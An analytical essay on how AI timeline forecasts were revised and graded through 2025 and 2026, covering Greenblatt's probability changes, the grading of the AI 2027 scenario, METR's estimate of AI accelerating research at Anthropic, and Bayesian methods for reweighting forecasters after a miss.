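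In August 2025, after OpenAI released its GPT-5 model, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, published an unusually explicit revision of an earlier forecast in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Greenblatt lowered the probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%.

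Almost none of this revision came from time passing, because full automation in the first eight months of 2025 had always been very unlikely. It came mainly from a missed signpost. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Greenblatt had thought that much larger training runs might raise this time horizon to eight hours at a 50% success rate by about the end of August. The horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. That was fast, but it did not include the very large jump that the quickest scenarios needed.

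Greenblatt then worked through the remaining steps. For automation by the start of 2029, models would probably have to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. The length of task they can complete would have to double every 96 days. Greenblatt expected it to double about every 170 days, and so gave this step alone a probability of around 25%. Automating all research engineering from there would probably take well over a year, and automating the rest of AI research perhaps another 3 to 18 months.

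The revision moved 10 percentage points out of the years before 2029, about half to 2029–2032 and half to later years or never. Spreading them in proportion to the existing probabilities would have given about 43% by the start of 2033, close to Greenblatt's 45%. Greenblatt also saw a reason to raise the 2033 figure, since another year of steady progress made it safer to extrapolate the trend, but did not think this outweighed the other considerations.

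One reader asked whether this was an overreaction to a single model. OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run, so a modest improvement would have been likely even if faster progress was possible. The objection is reasonable about GPT-5, but Greenblatt was also relying on the trend across the year's other models.

Eight months later, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt raised the probability of full automation by the end of 2028 back up to perhaps 26%, or 30% on a slightly weaker definition. Several new models in a row had beaten Greenblatt's expectations. AI systems had also completed software engineering (SWE) projects that would take people months or years, provided that the results were easy and inexpensive to check.

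Greenblatt identified an underestimate of the 50% time horizon on easily checked tasks that needed few new ideas. It seemed to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, and Greenblatt had expected about four times. This was partly because Greenblatt had not fully accounted for the two ways easy checking helps. Developers can train models on such tasks, and the models can keep testing and correcting their own work.

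A fivefold error about one kind of task changed the long-range probability by only about 11 points. Most AI research needs expensive experiments or good judgment, and Greenblatt thought judgment was improving much more slowly. More useful AI models also speed up AI research, but Greenblatt's earlier forecast already assumed that progress would accelerate as full automation approached, so adding this effect risked counting it twice.

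The same post includes a warning against revising one date by adding a delay to another. Greenblatt's median dates for two later milestones were about 3.5 years apart, but the median time from one to the other was only about 1.75 years, assuming the earlier one arrived before 2035. Each stage has a small chance of taking very long, and these chances add up, pushing the later median further out. So if the earlier milestone arrived tomorrow, it would be wrong to expect the later one in 3.5 years.

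The reversal doesn't show that the August revision was a mistake, and the deadline at the end of 2028 hasn't passed. Greenblatt described the numbers as unstable, and in a comment on *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) reported moving them slightly later again after more careful thought. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also changed direction, bringing forward dates that the group had earlier pushed back.

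### When revisions are predictable

A forecaster can rationally go from 25% to 15% and back to 26%, or make several revisions in the same direction, even though the first may look like dithering and the second like stubbornness. Consistency requires that their current probability equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If that average is higher than their current probability, they should raise the current probability now.

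The expected change in a forecast has to be zero, but the most likely direction of the change can be obvious. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. They will almost certainly become slightly more confident. The 99% chance of gaining one percentage point balances the 1% chance of losing 99.

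In another of Carlsmith's examples, someone thinks GPT-6, which was then hypothetical, has an 80% chance of being frighteningly capable. They would put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't, so their probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. They will probably become more worried, because an eight-point rise is four times as likely as a 32-point fall.

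The probability that an event will happen by a fixed deadline usually falls as time passes without it. In the table that began with a 20% chance for 2026, the forecaster gave the event a 70% chance by the end of 2030. If the event never happens, that probability falls to 62.5% at the end of the first year, then to 52%, 37.5%, 21% and finally zero. At the start, there was an 80% chance that the forecast would fall by 7.5 points in the first year and a 20% chance that it would rise by 30 points to 100%, so the expected change was zero. Starting lower to avoid the decline would make the forecast less accurate.

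Carlsmith points out that a forecaster should never think it more than 50% likely that their probability will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. Someone at 10% who sees a 60% chance of later being at 20% should expect their future probability to average at least 12%, so 10% is already too low.

Carlsmith used this kind of reasoning to find a mistake in an earlier report. The report gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the dangerous kind of system would exist by then, which implied a risk of about 8% once such systems existed. Carlsmith expected to be more worried than that when facing them, and concluded that 5% was too low. The reasoning works only if the later judgment will be better. People who are afraid of flying know that they will think a crash more likely once they are on board, but that gives them no reason to raise their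 estimate beforehand.

The same limits apply to Greenblatt's reversal. A consistent forecaster at 25% has at most an 88% chance of falling to 15%, and one at 15% has at most a 58% chance of rising to 26%. The chance of the whole sequence could therefore have been as high as about one in two, so it is no sign of inconsistency. Many repeated swings can be a sign of it. A reader of Carlsmith's essay calculated that ten swings from 20% up to 30% and back should have a chance of no more than half a percent.

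Tetlock's hedgehogs broke the averaging rule. Imagine a hedgehog who favours the "fast" hypothesis, starting at 50%, with the same 80% and 30% chances for the test. Bayes' rule requires a rise of 23 points if a model passes and a fall of 28 points if none does. The overall chance of a pass is 55%, so the expected change is zero. A hedgehog who makes 80% of the rise but only 19% of the fall can expect to gain almost 8 points before seeing any evidence. A fox, who makes about 60% of either change, has an expected gain close to zero.

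A grader can't tell from a single question whether a forecaster is updating too slowly or rationally changing the forecast as time passes. With many questions, the grader can look at each time the forecaster raised a probability and check how that probability changed afterwards. The first increases were too small if the probabilities kept rising on average, and too large if they tended to fall back.

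Small revisions are not a bad sign in themselves. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov et al., 2020) found that forecasters who update their beliefs incrementally are more accurate. This may be partly because people who follow a question closely get their news in small pieces, so an occasional forecaster would not necessarily improve by making smaller revisions. Someone who returns to a forecast after a year may need to make one large revision.

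## The AI 2027 scenario, graded from 2025 to late 2026

While Greenblatt was revising a handful of probabilities, the AI Futures Project had to revise a whole scenario, with dated events and numbers that anyone could check. The project's forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. By November 2026, the scenario seemed too slow in one respect, though it had previously looked too fast.

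*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company called OpenBrain from mid-2025 to the end of 2027. In 2025, AI agents are impressive but unreliable, and OpenBrain trains a model that is especially good at helping with AI research. Coding automation follows in early 2026, and China begins to concentrate its AI effort that summer. During 2027, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence because AI systems do more and more of the research that improves them. The scenario has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". Kokotajlo and colleagues said they aimed for predictive accuracy, and they made the scenario quantitative because claims about the future are so often vague.

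When AI 2027 was published, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but their medians were later. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's history of forecasts, so neither thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the group started drafting in January 2024, and he moved it a year later shortly before publication. Lifland's had moved earlier, from 2038.

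### Longer forecasts and a postponed doomsday

The first outside gradings came within months. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a post from autumn 2025, concluded that essentially all the predictions for August had come true by the end of September, and that progress was about one month behind the scenario. This was too generous, because the scenario had AI models scoring 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, and the best score was still only 81% at the end of the year. A one-month delay so early on also implies a longer one later. If five months of the scenario took six months in reality, and that ratio held, the events of January 2027 would come four months late.

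The authors were meanwhile becoming less confident in fast progress:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo gave his August figure after a conversation with Greenblatt, who revised his own forecast the same month. Lifland's July figure partly reflected corrections to the model behind the scenario. In November Kokotajlo said publicly that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in AI 2027, and the authors added a note to the scenario saying that 2027 had been their modal year. At the end of December the group released a new forecasting model, the AI Futures Model.

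Newspapers reported this as a retreat. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project replied in January 2026 that the coverage contained several errors, including comparing an old mode with new medians. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Several also presented the date on the new model's website as Kokotajlo's view, but the default settings were Lifland's and gave later dates.

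Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Comparing the old mode of 2027 with Lifland's new median gives a delay of about eight years instead. The group accepted some of the blame, since it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. The headline also confused two events. The date that had moved was for a technical milestone, and one of the scenario's two endings was written to be hopeful.

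### The February 2026 grading

Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026), who co-wrote the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They gave each numerical prediction a "pace of progress" multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. For example, if the scenario had a quantity doubling three times in a year and it doubled only twice, the multiplier would be 0.67.

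| Quantity | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Growth as in the April 2025 model | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |
| Speed-up of AI software research | Rising through 2025 | Behind |
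| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

The published figures are enough for a rough check of two rows. On SWE-bench Verified, models gained 2.5 of the 13 points predicted, or about 0.2 times the predicted pace, assuming linear progress. OpenAI's valuation took about six months after the scenario's publication to reach a level the scenario predicted it would reach in about two, or roughly a third of the predicted pace.

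Lifland and Kokotajlo summarised these results as progress at 65% of the scenario's pace. They grouped the predictions into categories and then combined the categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They thought these higher figures were less informative because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule. That seems right, since those seven predictions concern the same build-out of data centers and so aren't independent tests, and how much computing power companies buy was never the main uncertainty. Leading with the less flattering number also makes their assessment a little more credible.

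The METR time horizon has two figures because of a mistake in 2025, when the graph that the authors originally shared showed a curve their model had not produced. The time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace of that curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model in which AI advanced as fast as in the scenario. The 0.66 figure is the right one for grading what the authors told the public, because readers saw the graph. To judge whether their reasoning about time horizons was sound, the 1.04 figure is more appropriate, and it suggests that it was.

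The research speed-up needs separate treatment because it drives the scenario. The forecasters call it "uplift", meaning how many times faster work goes with AI than without it. Uplift was behind schedule mainly because they came to think their starting estimate had been too high. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the scenario. Correcting the forecast with a multiplier on the pace of progress would treat this error in the starting value as an error in speed, and so delay every later date.

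Lifland and Kokotajlo also judged most of the scenario's descriptive claims to be on pace. These verdicts are weaker evidence because the two were grading their own work and some of the claims were easy. They acknowledged that one passage, about companies giving models a written specification, was already true when they published it. They recorded a clear miss on competition. The scenario had OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals in late 2025, but they thought the actual lead among the top US companies was zero to two months.

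### Projecting the pace forward

In the scenario, the move from full coding automation to superintelligence takes up the whole of 2027. It starts about 21 months after publication and ends about 32 months after. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives 32 and 49 months, which land in December 2027 and May 2029. Other estimates of the pace give quite different dates:

| Pace relative to AI 2027 | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
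|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | November 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | June 2028 |
| 100% | January 2027 | December 2027 |

The choice between averaging categories and taking the median prediction therefore moves superintelligence by almost a year.

The calculation assumes that reality will stay the same fraction behind the scenario, but there are reasons to expect it to fall further behind or to catch up. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected companies to add computing power and staff more slowly in future. When they allowed for this using the AI Futures Model, the period moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. On the other hand, progress in the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, so a modest error about when that feedback begins could become a large error about what follows. A year of benchmark scores and revenue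 figures from before the feedback matters is weak evidence of how strong it will be.

The projection was also earlier than either author's own forecast. In February, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. They treated the grading as one more forecasting method, alongside their model and their general judgment.

### Shorter forecasts from April to August 2026

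The AI Futures Model, released in December, forecasts a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q1 2026 timelines update* reports that in April Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their AGI medians about a year and a half earlier, which for Kokotajlo reversed more than half of the delay since the scenario appeared.

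One reason for the change was new data. METR had revised its measurements, several new models had continued the fast recent trend, and Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time of the METR time horizon fell from 5.5 months to 4. Another was closer to a judgment call. Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, but lowered this to one-year tasks after being impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, which at four months each is a little over six months, or roughly a third of the total change.

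In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note to their grading that newer data put the pace nearer 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70–90%. The update dropped the oldest predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the scenario's worst misses, and this may explain part of the increase. Dropping them is sensible for measuring the current pace, but it means the change from 65% to 70–90% does not establish that the pace increased.

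The August grading also found new failures. AI 2027 describes China consolidating its AI projects in mid-2026, but the authors saw no sign that this had happened. They called public interest in AI their biggest predictive error, although they suspected they had picked a poor survey to measure it.

By then they were relying less on the METR time horizon, because nobody knew what length of task, if any, would correspond to an Automated Coder. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding. In the simplest version, the speed-up minus 1 has a constant doubling time. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding twice as fast, that the doubling time was five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. The speed-up minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

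The forecast date for the Automated Coder depends heavily on the first input, the current speed-up, which is hard to measure. A METR study had found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought its method made these figures too low. Responses to an internal survey at Anthropic had averaged 4 times. With the other two inputs fixed, a current speed-up of 1.2 would delay the Automated Coder to May 2029, and one of 4 would bring it forward to September 2027.

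The authors' overall forecasts for the Automated Coder were still wide:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They also clarified that the new dates assumed AI development would go as fast as was technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Some of them had assumed this before and others had not thought much about it, so their earlier dates are not strictly comparable with the new ones. If governments or companies slow AI development, the August forecasts cannot be graded as stated.

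### METR's report on Anthropic

The largest revision came in November 2026, from outside the group. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure how far AI is already speeding up AI development, which is the scenario's main subject. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

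METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, that score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR rounded this to about twice as fast and said 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

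Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The number is easy to reproduce, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. It is also easy to change:

| METR's estimate of the total acceleration | Total | AI's part, at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest across different ways of analysing the data | 1.1 | 1.08 |
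| Using models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.32 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 1.72 |
| Highest across different ways of analysing the data | 2.9 | 2.52 |

Readers can't check most of the reasoning that would help them choose a row. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Ajeya Cotra notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing the current acceleration mainly to AI. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the full version either.

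A rival explanation needs no secret evidence. In November 2026, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts, that OpenAI's models had similarly doubled their pace of improvement in 2024. OpenAI introduced reasoning models then, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, and nobody credited AI coding assistants with the speedup. Anthropic's models showed no such jump at the time, so their acceleration in late 2025 could be the same one-off improvement arriving later. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together fits this account fairly well. METR's view that non-AI causes were important in late 2025 is also compatible with it, so the dispute is mostly about why progress was still fast in October 2026, where METR's reasons are hidden.

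### A miss in the other direction

If the 1.7 figure is right, AI was speeding up AI research more than it does at the same point in the scenario. Lifland and colleagues put reality five months ahead of the scenario on this measure, nine months after grading it as behind pace. Less than three months earlier, they had published new forecasts from the AI Futures Model. Even the most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more in November 2026.

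The model missed badly, in the opposite direction from the miss the press had reported in January. It gave the outcome a 4% chance, for a log score of −3.2. However, the outcome is itself only an estimate. Suppose someone started from the model's 4% and thought METR was ten times as likely to report what it did if the true speed-up was at least 1.7 as if it was lower. They should then be only about 29% confident that the speed-up was at least 1.7. To be more confident, they would have to think that METR's evidence was stronger than this or that the model's 4% was too low. The forecasters had good reason to think the 4% was too low, because it came from a model with known limitations and was not their all-things-considered belief.

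They revised their forecasts substantially. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. All the authors now thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Both new forecasts assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown.

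They reached these dates in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
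| Extending the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them draw on data from one company over about one year. If Anthropic's acceleration had an unusual cause, they would tend to be wrong together.

The first method, a form of Bayesian updating, could also keep simulations that match the data for the wrong reasons. The authors run many simulated futures and discard those that do not show a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026. But if the model gave that outcome less than a 4% chance, fewer than 40 of every 1,000 simulations remain, and those have unusual settings. When the authors also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because the simulations that met the November condition alone had typically been growing faster than that.

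The authors considered both the model's settings and its structure as possible reasons it was wrong, but they called the analysis highly preliminary and drew no strong conclusions. Their results do give some clues. The research speed-up must recently have grown by a larger factor with each point on the capabilities index than it had before. In the typical surviving simulation, AI in September 2026 was already as good as a median human researcher at judging which research to pursue, a higher level than the model had usually assumed.

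Tom Davidson, whose simple model of an intelligence explosion the group also consulted, separated the possible errors more clearly. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three steps. Better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson thought the first step was much stronger than expected, but that the second, where a shortage of computing power for experiments could cancel out the gains in labour, had changed only slightly. If progress is faster but AI labour didn't cause it, the third step must be stronger, because the same effort is producing more. Davidson's timelines became much shorter, but his probability that progress would keep accelerating after AI automates research rose only moderately.

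### Tadepalli's case that people are updating too quickly

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, then partly took back that support in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), published on 22 November. The essay describes the group as predicting superintelligence in 2027, which is a stronger claim than a 35–65% chance, but most of its objections don't depend on that description.

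The first and most important objection is that METR measured only the automation of AI research. Many people with long timelines already accepted that this might happen. They doubt that the resulting AI would quickly become better than experts at everything else, since that may require data from fields where data is slow to collect. METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds. The AI Futures Model largely assumes that research automation would quickly lead to these broader abilities, so new evidence about research automation also brings forward the model's later milestones. Davidson's revision on the intelligence explosion is smaller for similar reasons.

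METR ruled out training compute as the main cause, but Tadepalli points out that it did not rule out the compute that researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive would want to give them more compute for experiments. Under a model by Greenblatt, if Anthropic's experimental compute was at twice its usual trend, progress would be 1.24 times as fast even without help from AI. That would be a sizeable contribution, but dividing 1.9 by 1.24 still leaves a factor of about 1.5 to explain.

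Tadepalli also finds the implied productivity of researchers hard to believe. Cotra had explained why it must be so high. Overall progress comes from both larger training runs and better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace on their own. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the compute for experiments stays on trend, labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra's rough guess was ten times, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

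Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli works out that this corresponds to a labour speed-up of only about 1.3 times, and to overall progress about 1.1 times as fast. This is good evidence that people exaggerate when asked to give the speed-up as a multiple. The survey probably understates AI's total effect, though, because it compares the newest AI with an older model and so leaves out whatever that model already contributed. Tadepalli expects the true speed-up to be somewhat higher than the survey implies.

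Another objection is that Google DeepMind, which many people had dismissed, returned to the frontier in autumn 2026 with its Gemini 4 models. If progress depended mainly on having the best internal AI, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli concedes that Google DeepMind's internal models are probably still behind its competitors'.

Tadepalli calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". That may be true of the wider debate, but it is a poor description of the AI Futures Project, whose medians moved later through most of 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

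Some people who expect fast progress share part of Tadepalli's concern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argued that anyone who made a major revision because of METR must have been wrong earlier, since Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in September. Nine days later, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the baseline instead of a possibility.

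### Which verdicts stand

AI 2027 is best known for predicting full coding automation and superintelligence in 2027, so in early December 2026 nobody could yet say whether those predictions had failed or succeeded.

Some of the scenario's smaller predictions already have final grades. It was right about OpenAI's revenue in 2025, about four months too early on the company's valuation, far off on SWE-bench Verified, and wrong about how far ahead the leading company would be. By the authors' own account, the prediction that China would consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026 also failed, though China could still do so later.

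The verdicts on the scenario as a whole came too soon. In autumn 2025 an early grader judged it substantially vindicated, based on its easiest predictions. In January 2026 newspapers treated a change in the authors' median forecasts as a missed deadline, though the deadline was almost two years away. The 65% figure was a fair summary of 2025, but it wasn't a fixed rate that could be used to calculate when superintelligence would arrive. The November update's subtitle, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", is also premature, because the update rests mainly on one partly redacted study and several of the update's authors might put the probability of the broader milestone below 50%.

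The verdict on the research speed-up isn't settled either. The speed-up was behind the scenario in February and ahead of it in November, but both judgments depended on estimates that the authors or METR might revise. If a later measurement showed that the November reading was too high, the model's 4% would look much less like a mistake.

If superintelligence does not arrive by the end of 2027, the scenario's central prediction will have missed its date, and the size of the miss will matter. The 65% projection implied arrival in May 2029, which would be 17 months late on a 32-month horizon.

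## How much weight to take from a forecaster after a miss

Few readers rely on a single forecaster. Someone following the argument over METR's report might put some trust in Kokotajlo's dates and some in Tadepalli's doubts, and a miss by either should move some of that trust to the other. Bayes' rule gives the amount, in two steps:

1. Multiply each forecaster's weight by the probability they gave to what happened.
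2. Divide each result by the total, so that the weights add up to 100% again.

Suppose A and B, the two invented forecasters, also made forecasts about a new event. A reader trusted them equally, and the event did not happen:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before | 50% | 50% |
| Probability given to the event | 60% | 20% |
| Probability given to what happened | 40% | 80% |
| Weight × that probability | 0.20 | 0.40 |
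| Weight after | 33% | 67% |

A and B also have long-range forecasts of 50% and 10% for something else, and the miss gives neither of them a reason to change those forecasts. (If it did, the reader should use the revised ones.) The reader can pool the two by taking their weighted average, which was 30% before the miss and is 23.3% after it. If the predicted event had happened, A's weight would have risen to 75% and the pooled long-range forecast to 40%. The reader's pooled chance of that event was 40%, so the expected long-range forecast was 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 23.3%, or 30%, which matches the forecast before the outcome was known, as consistency requires.

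Betting gives the same weights. Suppose A and B each have $100 and split it between "yes" and "no" in proportion to their probabilities. A bets $60 on yes and $40 on no, while B bets $20 on yes and $80 on no. The event doesn't happen, so they share the whole $200 in proportion to their bets on no. A gets 40/120 of it, or one third. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues note in *Small steps to accuracy* that prediction markets have this kind of weighting built in, because people who bet correctly grow richer and gain influence over the price.

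Some evidence suggests that weighting by past accuracy works in practice. A 2017 study by Atanasov and different co-authors found that it made polls of forecasters accurate enough to beat prediction markets. Other research has found that small crowds chosen for past performance can outperform larger, less selective ones. A 2005 study found no benefit. The positive findings support using track records in general, rather than this exact formula.

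The formula assumes that either A or B has the right probabilities. If both are poor forecasters, it just moves trust to the better of the two. An easy safeguard is to treat a baseline, such as the recent trend, as a third forecaster. If the baseline had given the event 10% and all three had started with equal weights, the miss would have left A with 19%, B with 38% and the baseline with 43%.

Under this rule, as with the log score, a forecaster can never recover from giving 0% to something that happened. A reader who thinks the forecaster only meant "very unlikely" should replace the 0% with something like 1% before multiplying.

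### When a miss should count for less

If A and B disagreed in the same way on five questions and none of the five events happened, the rule would cut A's weight to 3%. That is too harsh if all five events depended on the same product launch, because A's error would then be closer to one mistake than five.

The remedy is to raise each probability to a power between 0 and 1 before multiplying. Taking square roots (an exponent of 0.5) turns 0.4 into 0.63 and 0.8 into 0.89, so one miss leaves A with 0.63/(0.63 + 0.89), or 41%, of the weight.

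| Exponent | A's weight after one miss | Pooled long-range forecast after one miss | A's weight after five misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 23% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 27% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 29% | 33% |
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 50% |

For n questions with a correlation of r between each pair, the formula for equivalent independent predictions suggests an exponent of 1/(1 + (n − 1)r). Five questions with a correlation of 0.25 get an exponent of 0.5. With a correlation of 1, the exponent is 0.2, so five misses lower A's weight exactly as much as one miss would with an exponent of 1. This is correct because five questions that always have the same result provide only as much evidence as one.

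A lower exponent also suits a miss on a subject that only partly overlaps with the long-range forecast. No formula gives the number in that case, so the reader has to judge how much of the same reasoning went into both. The exponent should be 0, meaning that the miss does not carry over at all, in cases like these:

- The cause of the miss has no bearing on the later forecast. For example, a flood delayed the opening of a computing centre, and A's forecast for 2040 doesn't depend on when the centre opens.
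- The forecast had a condition that nobody met.
- The forecaster was openly passing on someone else's number, such as a company's announced release date, but worked out the long-range forecast independently.

Readers will probably find such reasons more easily for forecasters they agree with. They can guard against this by choosing the exponent before the deadline and using the same one for a hit as for a miss, since a prediction about a computing centre is equally relevant to 2040 whether it fails or comes true.

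### What one error shows about a person

People often draw a broader conclusion from a miss, that whoever made it is a fool or a fraud. Zack Davis, in *Being Wrong Doesn't Mean You're Stupid and Bad, Probably*, calculates how far one error should move that opinion. Davis supposes that half of people are stupid, a tenth are bad, and the two traits are independent, so 5% of people are both. The chance of being wrong about something is 90% for people with both traits, 85% for people with one of them and 80% for people with neither. After one error, the probability that someone is both stupid and bad is

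(0.90 × 5%) / (0.90 × 5% + 0.85 × 50% + 0.80 × 45%) = 4.5/83 ≈ 5.4%

The opinion barely changes because a sensible, honest person was almost as likely to make the error. On Davis's numbers, even ten errors in ten independent attempts would raise the probability from 5% to only about 11%. Being right once would have changed it more than being wrong once, lowering it from 5% to 2.9%, because being right is rarer.

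Davis's inputs are guesses. Davis assumed that stupidity and badness are independent to keep the algebra simple, but doubts that they are. The result is small partly because the observer has learned only that the person is "wrong about something," which is true of nearly everybody. One commenter pointed out that how a person arrived at an opinion, and how confidently they held it, can be much stronger evidence.

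The same method shows how much a forecaster's stated confidence matters. Suppose that events called 95% likely fail to happen 5% of the time when the forecaster is reliable and 30% of the time when the forecaster is unreliable. A reader who thought there was a 5% chance that the forecaster was unreliable should raise that estimate to 24% after one such failure. Davis's calculation is therefore a good defence of someone who was wrong about a hard question, but not of someone who said there was no doubt.

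### Comparing rivals' errors

Because the weights have to add up to 100%, a forecaster can miss and still gain weight. If A had given the event a 60% chance and B had given it 90%, and it had not happened, A's weight would have risen from 50% to 80%. Whether a miss should lower a forecaster's weight therefore depends on how the other forecasters did over the same period.

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, made this comparison in October 2026 for the previous 18 months of AI progress. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but were also too slow. AI company leaders were the main group to expect too much. Some of the forecasts came from Todd's own answers to a panel of forecasters in August 2025:

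| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
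| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
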